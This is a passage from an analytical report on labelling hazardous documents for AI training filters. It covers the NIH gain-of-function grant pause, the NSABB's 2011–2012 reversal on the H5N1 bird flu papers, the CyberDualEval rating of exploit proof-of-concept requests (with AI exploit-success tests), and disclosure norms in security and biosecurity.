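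NIH also searched its own grants. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said its director's office had asked its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases to identify projects that "could potentially fall under" the definition. Staff there drew up a list, then cut the projects they judged not to be dangerous gain-of-function research. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because the final decision belonged to a later stage.

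Critics gave a different account. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had overruled agency experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* put the total at more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis by the group's own count. The group also cited a letter to the White House, obtained by *Science*, in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

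Both sides have an interest in how people see the episode, but they agree that staff experts excluded some projects and that a senior official put them back. Much of the dispute seems to be about which question the staff should have answered. The director's office wanted every project that might meet the definition, but the staff decided which ones did. An annotator changes the question in a similar way when she is supposed to flag anything possibly hazardous but passes a document because she has concluded it is probably safe.

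This explains why NIH overruled the staff but does not show that the staff were wrong about the science. The Treatment Action Group argued that the tuberculosis studies were designed to confront existing drug resistance and immune evasion, without giving the bacterium any new resistance. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an enhancement. Suppose a laboratory strain of Organism Y has lost a harmful trait, and a researcher restores it to find out how it works. The restored strain is more dangerous than the laboratory strain but no more dangerous than the natural one. The 2026 policy still does not specify which comparison a reviewer should make.

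Flagging too much at first can make sense if someone soon sorts out the false alarms, but here that second stage did not yet exist. The pause began in the summer of 2025, and on 28 July 2026 NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that everything it had identified would remain paused until its own requirements were ready. The equivalent for O'Brien and colleagues would have been to remove every document their word list flagged before starting to build the classifier.

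The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the national panel. One passage gives them 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, and another gives them 180 days to issue guidance on implementing the policy. The 120-day deadline falls on 17 November, which fits the mid-November start date in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The staff who shortened the list cannot find out whether the panel would have agreed with them until it rules on the disputed projects.

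The delay also had downsides. In a July 2025 letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology warned NIH that suspending dozens of grants would hamper work on treatments and diagnostic tests and leave the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

### The case for local discretion

Two committees can reach different decisions without either making a mistake. Two universities might propose the same experiment, but if only one has a secure laboratory and experienced staff, it could be right to approve the experiment there and refuse it at the other. A local committee can learn about a laboratory and its staff more easily than officials in Washington can, and can notice when the work changes. The National Academies committee also considered it more effective to intervene early in a project than when the results are about to be published, and people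 at the institution are well placed to intervene early.

ASM (2026) defended the existing system more broadly, in which state, federal, international and institutional oversight all apply to pathogen research. Several layers of oversight may produce some inconsistency, but they also give more people a chance to notice a problem. A central decision is more uniform, but a mistake in it affects every project it covers, so if Memoli was wrong about the tuberculosis grants, he was wrong about all of them.

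One weakness of local control is that an institution benefits from the grants its committee reviews. The 2026 rules exclude members with a conflict of interest in a particular project, but committee members' employer still gains when projects go ahead. This is a good reason to have a national panel as well, which could also use cases from across the country to build up the precedents that local committees lack.

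Discretion is much harder to defend when annotators are labelling documents for a single model, because a document contains the same information whoever reads it, while a project's risk depends partly on where it happens. If annotators in two offices label copies of the same paper differently, a difference in laboratory security can't justify both labels. Annotators may still need freedom to flag hazards that the rubric's writers did not foresee, but the developer should then decide how everyone labels the case.

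### From projects to documents

Annotators would disagree over the same phrases that committees do. A rubric that asks whether a text poses a "substantial risk" is likely to cause the same argument as the 10% chance in the earlier example. Numbers help only if annotators can estimate them, so a developer would also need worked cases on both sides of each boundary. These should include cases where the answer depends on a comparison, such as the restored trait in Organism Y.

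Precedents should be easier to share among annotators than among universities, which review confidential proposals in separate committees. The national panel will report publicly on its recommendations every year, but it has to leave out sensitive details that might explain them. A developer can keep every disputed document, its final label and the reason for that label in one secure place, and let annotators search for similar cases before they decide. Without the reasons, annotators could copy an old decision and not notice that it depended on a detail missing from the new document.

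The audit of negative answers is also worth copying, because the spot checks of published filters did not cover the documents that had passed. Suppose researchers submit 2,000 negative answers in a year and eight are wrong. A random audit of 25% would include two of the eight on average, and auditors who spotted the errors could tell those researchers what they had overlooked. A developer cannot pay experts to read a quarter of a training set, but could pay them to read a random sample of the documents that passed, plus a larger share of those that scored just below the classifier's threshold.

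Other parts of the committees' work have no close equivalent in labelling. A committee worried about one experiment can ask the researcher why she needs it and then require a safer version, but an annotator can do neither. At most, a developer could delete a worrying paragraph and keep the rest.

Committees also consider benefits. The 2026 policy directs reviewers to weigh the possible value of research for vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. An annotator should leave that weighing to the developer.

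A developer should not treat a committee's decision about a project as a hazard label for the resulting papers. A committee might approve a project because the laboratory is secure and the medical benefits are large, but the final paper could still contain a detail that would help an attacker. It might reject another project because the laboratory is unsafe, even if everything the researchers planned to write is already in textbooks.

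## The US biosecurity board's reversal on two bird flu papers, 2011–2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government, first saw two bird flu studies in October 2011. The experiments were over and the authors had already sent their manuscripts to *Science* and *Nature*, so the board had to judge documents instead of planned projects, much as an annotator would. In November it advised the journals to leave out the details. Four months later it read revised versions and advised publishing both.

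### A unanimous first verdict

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. Each group made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's virus was milder than Fouchier's.

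According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight board members received the manuscripts first, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined them. They spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanged hundreds of emails and held more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended restricting papers for the first time. It advised the journals to publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials.

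The members gave their reasons in a January 2012 statement in *Science*, which also appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the details could help someone make a similar virus as a weapon, and that this possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction at first, but the data and the expert analysis convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat.

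Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, disagreed with the board. He told Zimmer, in *Should the new flu stay secret?*, that its advice had no scientific basis because nobody could conclude from ferrets how the virus would spread among people. He also objected that a scientific paper is meant to let others repeat the work. The editors of *Science* were willing to consider leaving details out, but their decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan, which did not yet exist, for giving those details to responsible scientists who asked.

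### A second panel in Geneva

On 16–17 February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some who had worked directly on the research and others from countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They preferred full disclosure on public health grounds. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" because nobody could quickly set up a system that would get the details to the right people around the world and keep them secret. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group still wanted publication to wait for a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the work to the public.

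Two groups of experts had reached opposite conclusions about the same papers within three months, each by consensus. Members of the mock grant panels described earlier also agreed much more within panels than between them. But the Geneva group had a different task. WHO asked it for practical solutions and told it not to debate the wider concerns. The group also heard unpublished data and explanations from the researchers. Most of its members were academic flu scientists, while the American board included specialists in national security and law.

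### The vote in March

After the Geneva meeting, Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the board to review the new versions on 29–30 March. Members read in silence for two hours, heard from both researchers and reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours more. They then backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority concluded that the manuscripts were not "immediately enabling", because the viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The majority also thought the results could help health officials watch for worrying changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. They feared that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding health information, which could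 damage cooperation against pandemics.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately and directly. They believed his virus was as harmful as its natural parent, which often kills the people it infects. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon. Mutations that arose in a laboratory might not match those in nature, so looking for them could distract health officials from more important ones. The dissenters also thought existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because he had used less virulent strains.

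The two sides may have been interpreting the same fact differently. The board's later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records a clarification from one of the authors. The modified virus spread through the air, but it killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The natural virus also killed ferrets only when given this way. A member could take this as evidence that the airborne virus was not especially deadly, or that it was just as dangerous as the natural one. Both conclusions depend on how well ferrets predict what would happen in people, which the experiments could not settle.

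The majority approved Fouchier's manuscript but asked for scientific clarifications and advised him not to add any information that would help someone make a virus both highly dangerous and airborne. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that even the 12 who voted in favour were uneasy about how dangerous the virus really was.

### Was the meeting one-sided?

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who had voted against Fouchier's paper and for Kawaoka's, complained about the meeting in a letter that leaked in April. His main charges appear in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from CIDRAP News, which his own research centre publishes. He believed officials at NIH, which had funded both studies, had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought they were more interested in getting the government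 out of a difficult position than in weighing the risks, though he did not accuse them of a sinister motive.

Osterholm's most serious complaint was that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's decision would affect them too. He also said nobody involved in frontline H5N1 surveillance had spoken, and that the classified security briefing was nearly useless because it did not cover careless or rogue scientists.

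Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected these charges point by point, as CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports. She said that members had received a draft agenda a week before the meeting and that her staff could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said that the board's members were experts the government had chosen for their impartiality, and that many had told her the briefing was thorough. She added that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance work.

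Osterholm also said he had recommended independent experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. Even if Patterson was right on every point she disputed, scientists with a stake in the result had supplied part of the evidence. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted it had crossed his mind that voting against publication might upset NIH, which funds many board members' research, but he said he had followed his conscience.

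### Approval and publication

The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) repeated the majority's view that the papers would help surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May.

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which was conducting its own review. According to slides from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the government saw an export licence as its only available instrument. Fouchier at first refused to apply. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without one. He eventually applied under protest, the government granted the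 licence in late April, and *Science* published his paper in June.

Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015. It held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence. The case therefore left open whether a scientist needs an export licence to publish.

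### New evidence or a different choice?

On one reading of the reversal, the experts learned more and sensibly changed their minds. On another, they gave opposite advice about much the same text because they faced a different choice. The board's documents and its members' comments describe five changes between the reviews:

| What changed | Did it affect how useful the text would be to an attacker? |
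|---|---|
| The authors clarified the manuscripts, especially on lethality | No, but it could correct a misreading |
| The board saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in the wild | Probably not, since the board cited them mainly as evidence of benefits |
| Security officials gave a classified briefing | Unknown |
| A new federal policy required agencies to check funded research for dual-use risks | No, though it might catch later experiments earlier |
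| The government had found no secure way to share redacted details | No, but it made redaction impractical |

The confusion over lethality is the best evidence for the first reading. Fouchier told Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, that the original manuscript had included the information about lethality but had not made it clear enough. In the autumn, the board believed that the findings would enable others to make a dangerous airborne virus, but in March the majority no longer thought the manuscripts would enable misuse in the near term. The lack of a way to share redacted details cannot have been a good reason for this new judgement about the hazard.

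Keim also suspected that the board would have rejected the original manuscripts again in March, even with the new evidence. If so, the rewording changed the board's decision. Yet Yong reports that the revised manuscripts contained no new data, only clearer explanations, and Fouchier's still included the full genetic sequence of his virus. An attacker would have learned at least as much from the new version as from the old one. If the majority was right in March, the board had overestimated the danger in November because it misunderstood the paper. Dissenters such as David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, found nothing in the revision that reduced their concern.

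The evidence for the second reading is also strong. Collins told the board that export controls and freedom-of-information laws in other countries would make it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Members therefore had to choose between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it at all. Ken Berns, a board member, explained the reversal in *One Study, Two Paths* by saying that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work".

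Removing an option can change a vote even if nobody learns anything about the paper. Suppose two members both think redaction is best but disagree about what to do without it:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Advice in November | Advice in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Redact | Publish in full | Withhold | Redact | Publish in full |
| Member B | Redact | Withhold | Publish in full | Redact | Withhold |

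Neither member has changed her mind. If 12 members ranked the options for Fouchier's paper like Member A and six like Member B, the board would be unanimous in November and split 12–6 in March, as it was. The unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper would also fit if every member preferred publishing a less dangerous paper to withholding it.

Several members seem to have had preferences like these, since Keim and several colleagues said after the vote that they would still have preferred controlled access. If just three of the 12 members who voted for full publication of Fouchier's paper felt this way, that option would have had no majority with redaction on the ballot. Nobody can tell how many of the 12 did, because Keim would not reveal his vote and some of the others may have voted against full publication.

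The board's test for redaction may also have become narrower. In January, members justified redaction by saying that the harm of full publication exceeded its benefits. In March, the board said it supported full communication unless misuse could cause a significant, near-term risk, or the risks were too great for any benefit to justify. A member who expected misuse to take ten years could have voted for redaction under the January wording and for publication under the March wording. But the board used the same analytical tools in both reviews, and these already covered how soon harm might occur, so the test may have changed less than the wording suggests.

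The new federal policy influenced some votes, though it made neither paper safer. Keim said his view of the danger had always depended on what experiment might come next, and he expected the policy to catch dangerous experiments earlier. That was reasonable to consider when advising on publication, but an annotator who considered it would be labelling future research as well as the document.

Each reading explains part of the reversal. The clearer manuscripts probably persuaded some members that Fouchier's virus was less dangerous than they had thought, while losing the option to redact pushed others who still had doubts towards full publication. Both changes came before a single vote, so the result cannot show how much each mattered. Asking members to vote on the original manuscript again, or to rate the hazard separately from their advice, would have helped distinguish the two effects.

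### Disagreement at one time and change over time

The board's members had the same manuscript, briefings and choices, but they split 12–6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's paper. Two members chosen at random would have agreed 53% of the time (81 of 153 possible pairs, with 66 for publication and 15 against). A panel of three members chosen at random would have had a majority against publication about a quarter of the time.

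These figures describe one unusually difficult paper. The same people judged Kawaoka's paper at the same meeting, and every pair of them agreed. About four of the board's voting members did not take part, and their votes could have made the result anything from 16–6 to 12–10.

The reversal is a poor measure of how stable expert judgement is over time. In November every member had recommended publishing both papers without the details. By March that option was not available, so no member could choose it again, even if her opinion had not changed. The six dissenters ended up favouring a stricter outcome than they had in November, and the majority a looser one.

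In 2005 the board recommended full publication of two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus. Keim later said that the 1918 papers raised many of the same issues as the H5N1 papers and that he wished the board had had more time to discuss them. The contrast with 2011 may suggest that the board's standards had changed, but the papers and the state of flu research were also different.

The board never had the same people judge the same text twice with the same question, options and background information, so the case is not a proper test of how stable expert judgments are. It does show that expert advice about a document can reverse within four months, and that the vote count alone is not enough to explain why.

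### Keeping labels that can be checked later

A developer can avoid this problem by recording each annotator's reasons with her label. The board published the majority's and the minority's arguments, which is more than most labelling projects do, but did not link them to individual members. In its March report, the board also called for a secure way to share sensitive results but did not say that the lack of one had affected any votes, though Berns thought it had. Several members told CTV News that they had not had a chance to approve the report's final wording (*U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*). Annotators should therefore write their own reasons before anyone summarises them.

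The form could ask about the four features that, according to the board's November 2012 report, might justify restricting H5N1 research: the work produces a more harmful virus, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. If every member had rated Fouchier's paper separately on each feature, readers could see whether the 12 and the six disagreed mainly about the virus or about how easily someone could misuse the paper. The board acknowledged that these ratings would still require judgement, and that one feature could sometimes outweigh the rest.

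A developer should also keep the dissenting labels. Recording the vote on Fouchier's paper as just "publish" would be misleading, because a third of the voters disagreed and the majority wanted changes. With a short note of the dissenters' concern, later reviewers would know what to check if new evidence appeared.

Each label should refer to an exact version of a document. A training set can easily contain an early draft of a paper, the published version and a news story about it, and a label for one may be wrong for another that lacks a crucial detail. If two versions contain the same useful information but get different labels, the annotators may have reacted to the wording, as the board perhaps did. The record for each label should also include the rubric, the available answers and any background material. An annotator who could choose "remove the details" last month but only "keep" or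 "remove" today is answering a different question, so the developer should not combine her old and new labels.

If annotators relabel a few old documents without seeing their first answers, the results can reveal drift in their standards and help to explain disagreements between them. Suppose an annotator flags 20 of 200 documents in January. In May, with everything else unchanged, she again flags 20, but only 15 are the same. Of her 40 flags across both rounds, 30 match, so her positive agreement with herself is 75%. If her positive agreement with a colleague is 70%, much of their apparent disagreement may come from her inconsistency, which discussing threat models would probably not fix.

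Some labels should change as new facts emerge. In its November 2012 report, the board noted that better countermeasures against H5N1 could alter how much of the research people should share. A developer can test for this separately by having annotators repeat their labels, then giving them the new facts and asking whether they want to revise the labels. Corrected labels will only help with future models, though, because a model already trained on a document may have learned its contents. Osterholm had a similar worry that publishing the flu papers could not be undone.

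## Three security researchers rate 430 proof-of-concept requests

Nobody could test which members of the biosecurity board were right about the bird flu papers. Judgments about computer security are easier to test, because researchers can attack a copy of a program and see what happens. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) had three security researchers rate 430 requests for code that demonstrates a software flaw. They reported how far the ratings differed and checked some of the ratings by having AI models attempt the attacks.

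The benchmark tests whether AI models answer safe security requests and refuse risky ones, so the experts rated requests instead of documents. They judged how much a correct answer would help an attacker, which is similar to judging how hazardous a document is.

### From a flaw to a working attack

A proof of concept shows that a flaw in a program is real, often by making the program crash. An exploit uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as private files or control of the machine. Defenders need proofs of concept to confirm a reported flaw and check that a fix works, and security researchers often publish them.

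Some proofs of concept are much closer to a working exploit than others. *Exploit Maturity*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, records an industry definition under which proof-of-concept code "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker", while a functional exploit works in most situations where the flaw exists. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) notes that many proofs of concept only crash or freeze a program, so treating them as a sign that a working exploit will follow produces many false alarms. But if a flaw lets strangers run commands on a server, the simplest proof of concept runs a command, and an attacker only has to change that command.

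Saebo and colleagues therefore scored each request on four levels, according to how much work would remain once someone had a correct proof of concept:

| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Who could finish the attack | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is real | An expert exploit developer, after major new research | 99 |
| 2 | A limited foothold that helps with later work | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
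| 3 | A clearly dangerous capability that still needs adapting to the target | An experienced attack specialist | 80 |
| 4 | Unauthorised access or damage, at once or after trivial changes | A competent engineer or even a basic operator | 193 |

For their main results, they counted levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky.

### What the annotators had to imagine

The three annotators averaged more than five years of practical experience. Each rated every request separately, using a written rubric with worked examples. They could answer "uncertain", but did so for only 24 of the 1,290 ratings.

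The instructions dealt with several problems that earlier cases left open. Annotators had to ignore any stated purpose, such as "for research", and consider only what the code would let someone do next. They did not decide which requests a model should refuse, because the researchers set the risk threshold separately. If the remaining work was hard to judge, annotators asked what kind of practitioner could finish it. The answer describes the least skilled attacker who could succeed, so they did not have to agree on an attacker in advance.

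The annotators still had to imagine the proof of concept from a description of the flaw. They pictured the least dangerous code that would demonstrate the flaw, so two of them could disagree because they pictured different code. Someone labelling a training document can read the text itself, which should remove this source of disagreement. But she would have to work out what the document was about and whether its code worked, while these annotators knew the flaw and could assume the answer was correct.

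The annotators could also press a button to see a model's score and a short rationale. The system logged whether they had looked before rating, but Saebo and colleagues do not report how often they did. If two annotators followed the same suggestion, their agreement would be weak evidence that their own judgements matched.

### Four figures for the same ratings

The agreement figures look quite different from one another. The right-hand column gives a rough estimate of what chance would produce if each annotator used the four levels as often as they appear in the final labels:

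| Measure | Observed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings at the same level | 52.5% | 31% |
| Pairs within one level | 86.8% | 59% |
| Pairs on the same side of the safe/risky line | 82.4% | 54% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.615 | 0 |

Exact agreement is the strictest measure because it treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. Agreement within one level is much more lenient, and on a four-level scale even random ratings would agree more than half the time. The safe/risky figure counts only differences that would change the decision. Correcting its 82.4% for chance with the kappa formula gives about 0.62, so its advantage over the alpha is smaller than it looks.

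By the usual convention, alpha should exceed 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026). The 95% interval here is 0.560 to 0.665, so even its upper end is just below 0.667.

This kind of alpha also weights disagreements in a way that may not suit a filter. On an ordered scale, the distance between two levels depends on how many ratings lie between them:

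distance = half the ratings at the lower level + all ratings in between + half the ratings at the higher level

Alpha squares this distance. If we estimate the distances from the final labels, levels 2 and 3 are 29 + 40 = 69 apart, while levels 3 and 4 are 40 + 96.5 = 136.5 apart because level 4 is so common. A disagreement between 3 and 4 therefore counts nearly four times as much as one between 2 and 3, although only a disagreement between 2 and 3 changes whether a request is classed as safe or risky.

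The published figures also show where the important disagreements came from:

| Gap between two ratings | Pairs | Pairs that cross the safe/risky line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 652 | 0 |
| One level | about 426 | about 55 |
| Two or three levels | about 164 | about 164 |
| Total | 1,242 | 219 |

When a four-level scale is split in the middle into safe and unsafe, two ratings that differ by two or more levels always fall on opposite sides. These wide gaps account for three-quarters of the conflicts over whether a request was safe. Rewriting the boundary between levels 2 and 3 would therefore have resolved at most a quarter of the conflicts. In the rest, the annotators had very different ideas of what the proof of concept would provide.

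Saebo and colleagues do not report how often all three annotators agreed, but the number of matching pairs implies that they chose the same level for at most 217 of the 406 requests that all three scored, and possibly for as few as 111. One annotator matched each of the others about 49% of the time, while those two matched each other 59% of the time.

### Moving the line

A stricter developer might accept only level 1, which would reduce the number of safe requests from 157 to 99. A more permissive one might refuse only level 4, which would raise it to 237. Saebo and colleagues show how the models' results change with the threshold, but report the annotators' agreement only for the middle one.

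We can work out some of what they left out. About 371 pairs differed by one level without crossing the middle line, so each would cross one of the two alternative lines. Each of the 164 wide gaps would also cross at least one of them. That makes at least 535 crossings in total, so the annotators must have agreed less than 79% of the time on at least one of the two lines. At least one alternative policy would therefore have produced less consistent labels from the same ratings.

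A medical study shows how large this effect can be. *Inter-Reader Reliability of Early FDG-PET/CT Response Assessment Using the Deauville Scale* (Kluge, Chavdarova and colleagues, 2016) compared five sets of expert ratings of scans from 100 young cancer patients, on a five-point scale of how much active tumour remained. Two readers picked at random gave the same score 42% of the time. When the scores were reduced to yes or no, they agreed on 67% of scans with the line between 2 and 3, and on 86% with the line between 3 and 4. Kappa also rose, from 0.36 to 0.56. One reader had given 52 scans a score of 3, far more than anyone else, which affects agreement much more with the lower line.

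Even the 86% agreement depended heavily on patients with good results. When one reader put a scan on the good side of the threshold, a second agreed 92% of the time, compared with only 64% when the first put it on the bad side. A filter's developer should not choose a threshold just because annotators agree most about it, since that threshold may let through documents that the developer considers too dangerous.

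### When the scores conflict

If at least two annotators chose the same level, Saebo and colleagues used it. Otherwise they averaged the ratings and rounded to the nearest level. If the average fell halfway between two levels, they rounded towards the most senior expert's rating.

| Ratings | How the rule works | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4 | Majority | 4 (risky) |
| 1, 1, 4 | Majority | 1 (safe) |
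| 1, 2, 4 | Average of 2.33 | 2 (safe) |
| 1, 3, 4 | Average of 2.67 | 3 (risky) |
| 2, 3, "uncertain" | Average of 2.5 | Whichever the senior expert chose |

The senior expert's rating could have settled at most 24 of the 430 labels. It mattered only when the average fell halfway between two whole numbers. Three different whole-number ratings from 1 to 4 can't produce such an average, so at least one vote had to be "uncertain". The pair counts show that the 24 uncertain votes fell on 24 different requests.

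The rule has a bigger effect in the second and third rows, where a request counts as safe even though one expert thought almost anyone could use the answer in an attack. A more cautious project might take the highest rating instead.

### Why some security questions get better agreement

CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a test in which six analysts assessed nine software flaws from the same information. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.807 on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or at least had a proof of concept, but only 0.122 on how seriously an attack could affect people's safety. The first question is mostly about recorded facts, while the second requires a forecast.

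The comparison is not exact, because the safety question had more answer options and this version of kappa counts "none" versus "minor" as the same size of disagreement as "none" versus "catastrophic". No two analysts differed by more than two of the four possible steps on safety. Five of the six analysts had helped write the scheme, and all could revise their answers after a discussion. Even so, the result fits the earlier findings that experts agree more about what a text contains than about what someone could do with it.

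*CyberDualEval* does not show whether its annotators would have given the same ratings later. They could revise their answers, but they did not rate the requests a second time without seeing their earlier answers. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) studied a related task in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. They surveyed users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for rating how severe a security flaw is. Nine months after the main survey, 59 of these users rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The errors in the main survey had more to do with problems in the scoring system than with the raters' experience.

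### Testing the ratings with real attacks

To check the scores, Saebo and colleagues had two openly available AI models try to write working exploits for 76 of the flaws. Each model tried with a working proof of concept and without one, and everything else stayed the same. To succeed, a model usually had to write a script that retrieved a hidden secret from a vulnerable copy of the program but not from a repaired copy. The results at the upper levels were:

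| Model | Level | Success without the proof of concept | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The models also used much less computation at these levels when they had the proof of concept. Saebo and colleagues report that the proof of concept's usefulness jumped between levels 2 and 3, which supports setting the cutoff there.

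This result is unusually good evidence for a hazard label because it did not depend on another expert's opinion. It suggests that, on average, the scale separates proofs of concept that are close to an attack from those that are not. The success rates with help also rise with the level, from 71% and 75% at level 3 to 96% at level 4.

The evidence for the exact levels is weaker. DeepSeek's three extra successes at level 3 could easily be luck, though its 11 at level 4 are much less likely to be. MiMo gained more at level 3 than at level 4, perhaps because it already solved most of the level 4 tasks without help. Level 1 had only 12 tasks and level 2 had 13. Saebo and colleagues also chose tasks they could test reliably rather than a random sample.

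The test is also of little use for checking individual labels. If one annotator rated a request 1 and another rated it 4, an average over two dozen other requests can't show who was right. And because a level 4 proof of concept is by definition nearly an attack, success with one mainly confirms that the annotators recognised how close it was.

A proof of concept can score high and still add little danger, because an attacker might have succeeded without it. MiMo succeeded at 21 of the 27 level 4 tasks with no proof of concept. For a filter, the difference between success with and without the document is more useful than the score, and this experiment measures that difference.

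Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Neither model succeeded at nine level 1 tasks for which the researchers had no known working exploit. Those flaws may be impossible to exploit in the test setup, or a better attacker may be able to exploit them with more time. Suciu and colleagues point out that one working exploit proves a flaw can be exploited, while it is much harder to prove that a flaw can't be. A "safe" label may therefore be wrong for years before anyone finds out.

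Developers can also compare labels with what happens after a flaw becomes public. Suciu and colleagues studied records on 103,137 flaws and found that existing scores were poor at predicting which ones would get functional exploits. A month after disclosure, their own method, which takes account of new write-ups and code, was right about 86% of the flaws it flagged, compared with 49% for existing methods. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that established severity scores tended to be higher for flaws that attackers later exploited, though a score that is right on average can still be a poor guide to a particular flaw. Records of real attacks also depend on which targets attackers chose, so they don't measure only how dangerous the information was.

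### Why biological text is harder to check

Researchers can copy a program, attack the copy in isolation and restore it within minutes, and nobody gets hurt if the attack works. Testing a paper about a dangerous organism the same way would mean trying to make the organism, and a successful test would create the danger that the label is supposed to prevent.

Researchers could use a harmless organism instead, but a method that works on one organism may fail on another. They would also need many people of similar skill, some with the document and some without it, because one person might fail because of clumsy laboratory work. An AI model can attempt dozens of exploits under nearly identical conditions, while laboratory work takes far longer and is much harder to repeat exactly.

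Even a successful laboratory test would not show whether the last steps of an attack would work. The biosecurity board had results from ferrets, and its members still disagreed about what the virus would do in people. Amazon's researchers avoided such experiments by asking experts to estimate whether attack plans would succeed, but this method uses one expert judgement to check another.

Parts of a biological label can still be tested safely. Li and colleagues gave model judges an altered-value test. Giving human annotators the same test with harmless procedures would show whether they can recognise a working method, but not how much work the method would save an attacker.

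## Disclosure norms in computer security and in biosecurity

Security researchers routinely publish attacks on popular programs, while a biologist who publishes a way around a vaccine may have to defend the decision for years. Opinions vary within each field, but experts probably bring some of their field's habits to labeling. A developer who recruits from both fields may get different labels for texts that carry much the same risk.

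### Why security researchers publish attacks

*Securing Medical Research*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, describes how computer security researchers came to publish the flaws they found. In the early days of public computing, they privately told the vendor, the company behind the software, so that attackers would not hear of the flaw. Vendors often ignored them, because a flaw that nobody knew about did not seem urgent. Researchers then started announcing that flaws existed, without giving the details. Vendors threatened to sue them or called the flaws theoretical, so the researchers began publishing everything, sometimes including working attack code, a practice that became known as full disclosure.

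Schneier considers the public disclosure of flaws the main reason that vendors now fix them quickly. Once vendors took reports seriously, most researchers began warning the vendor first and publishing a month or more later, a practice now usually called coordinated disclosure. He thinks vendors would go back to ignoring reports if researchers could no longer threaten to publish.

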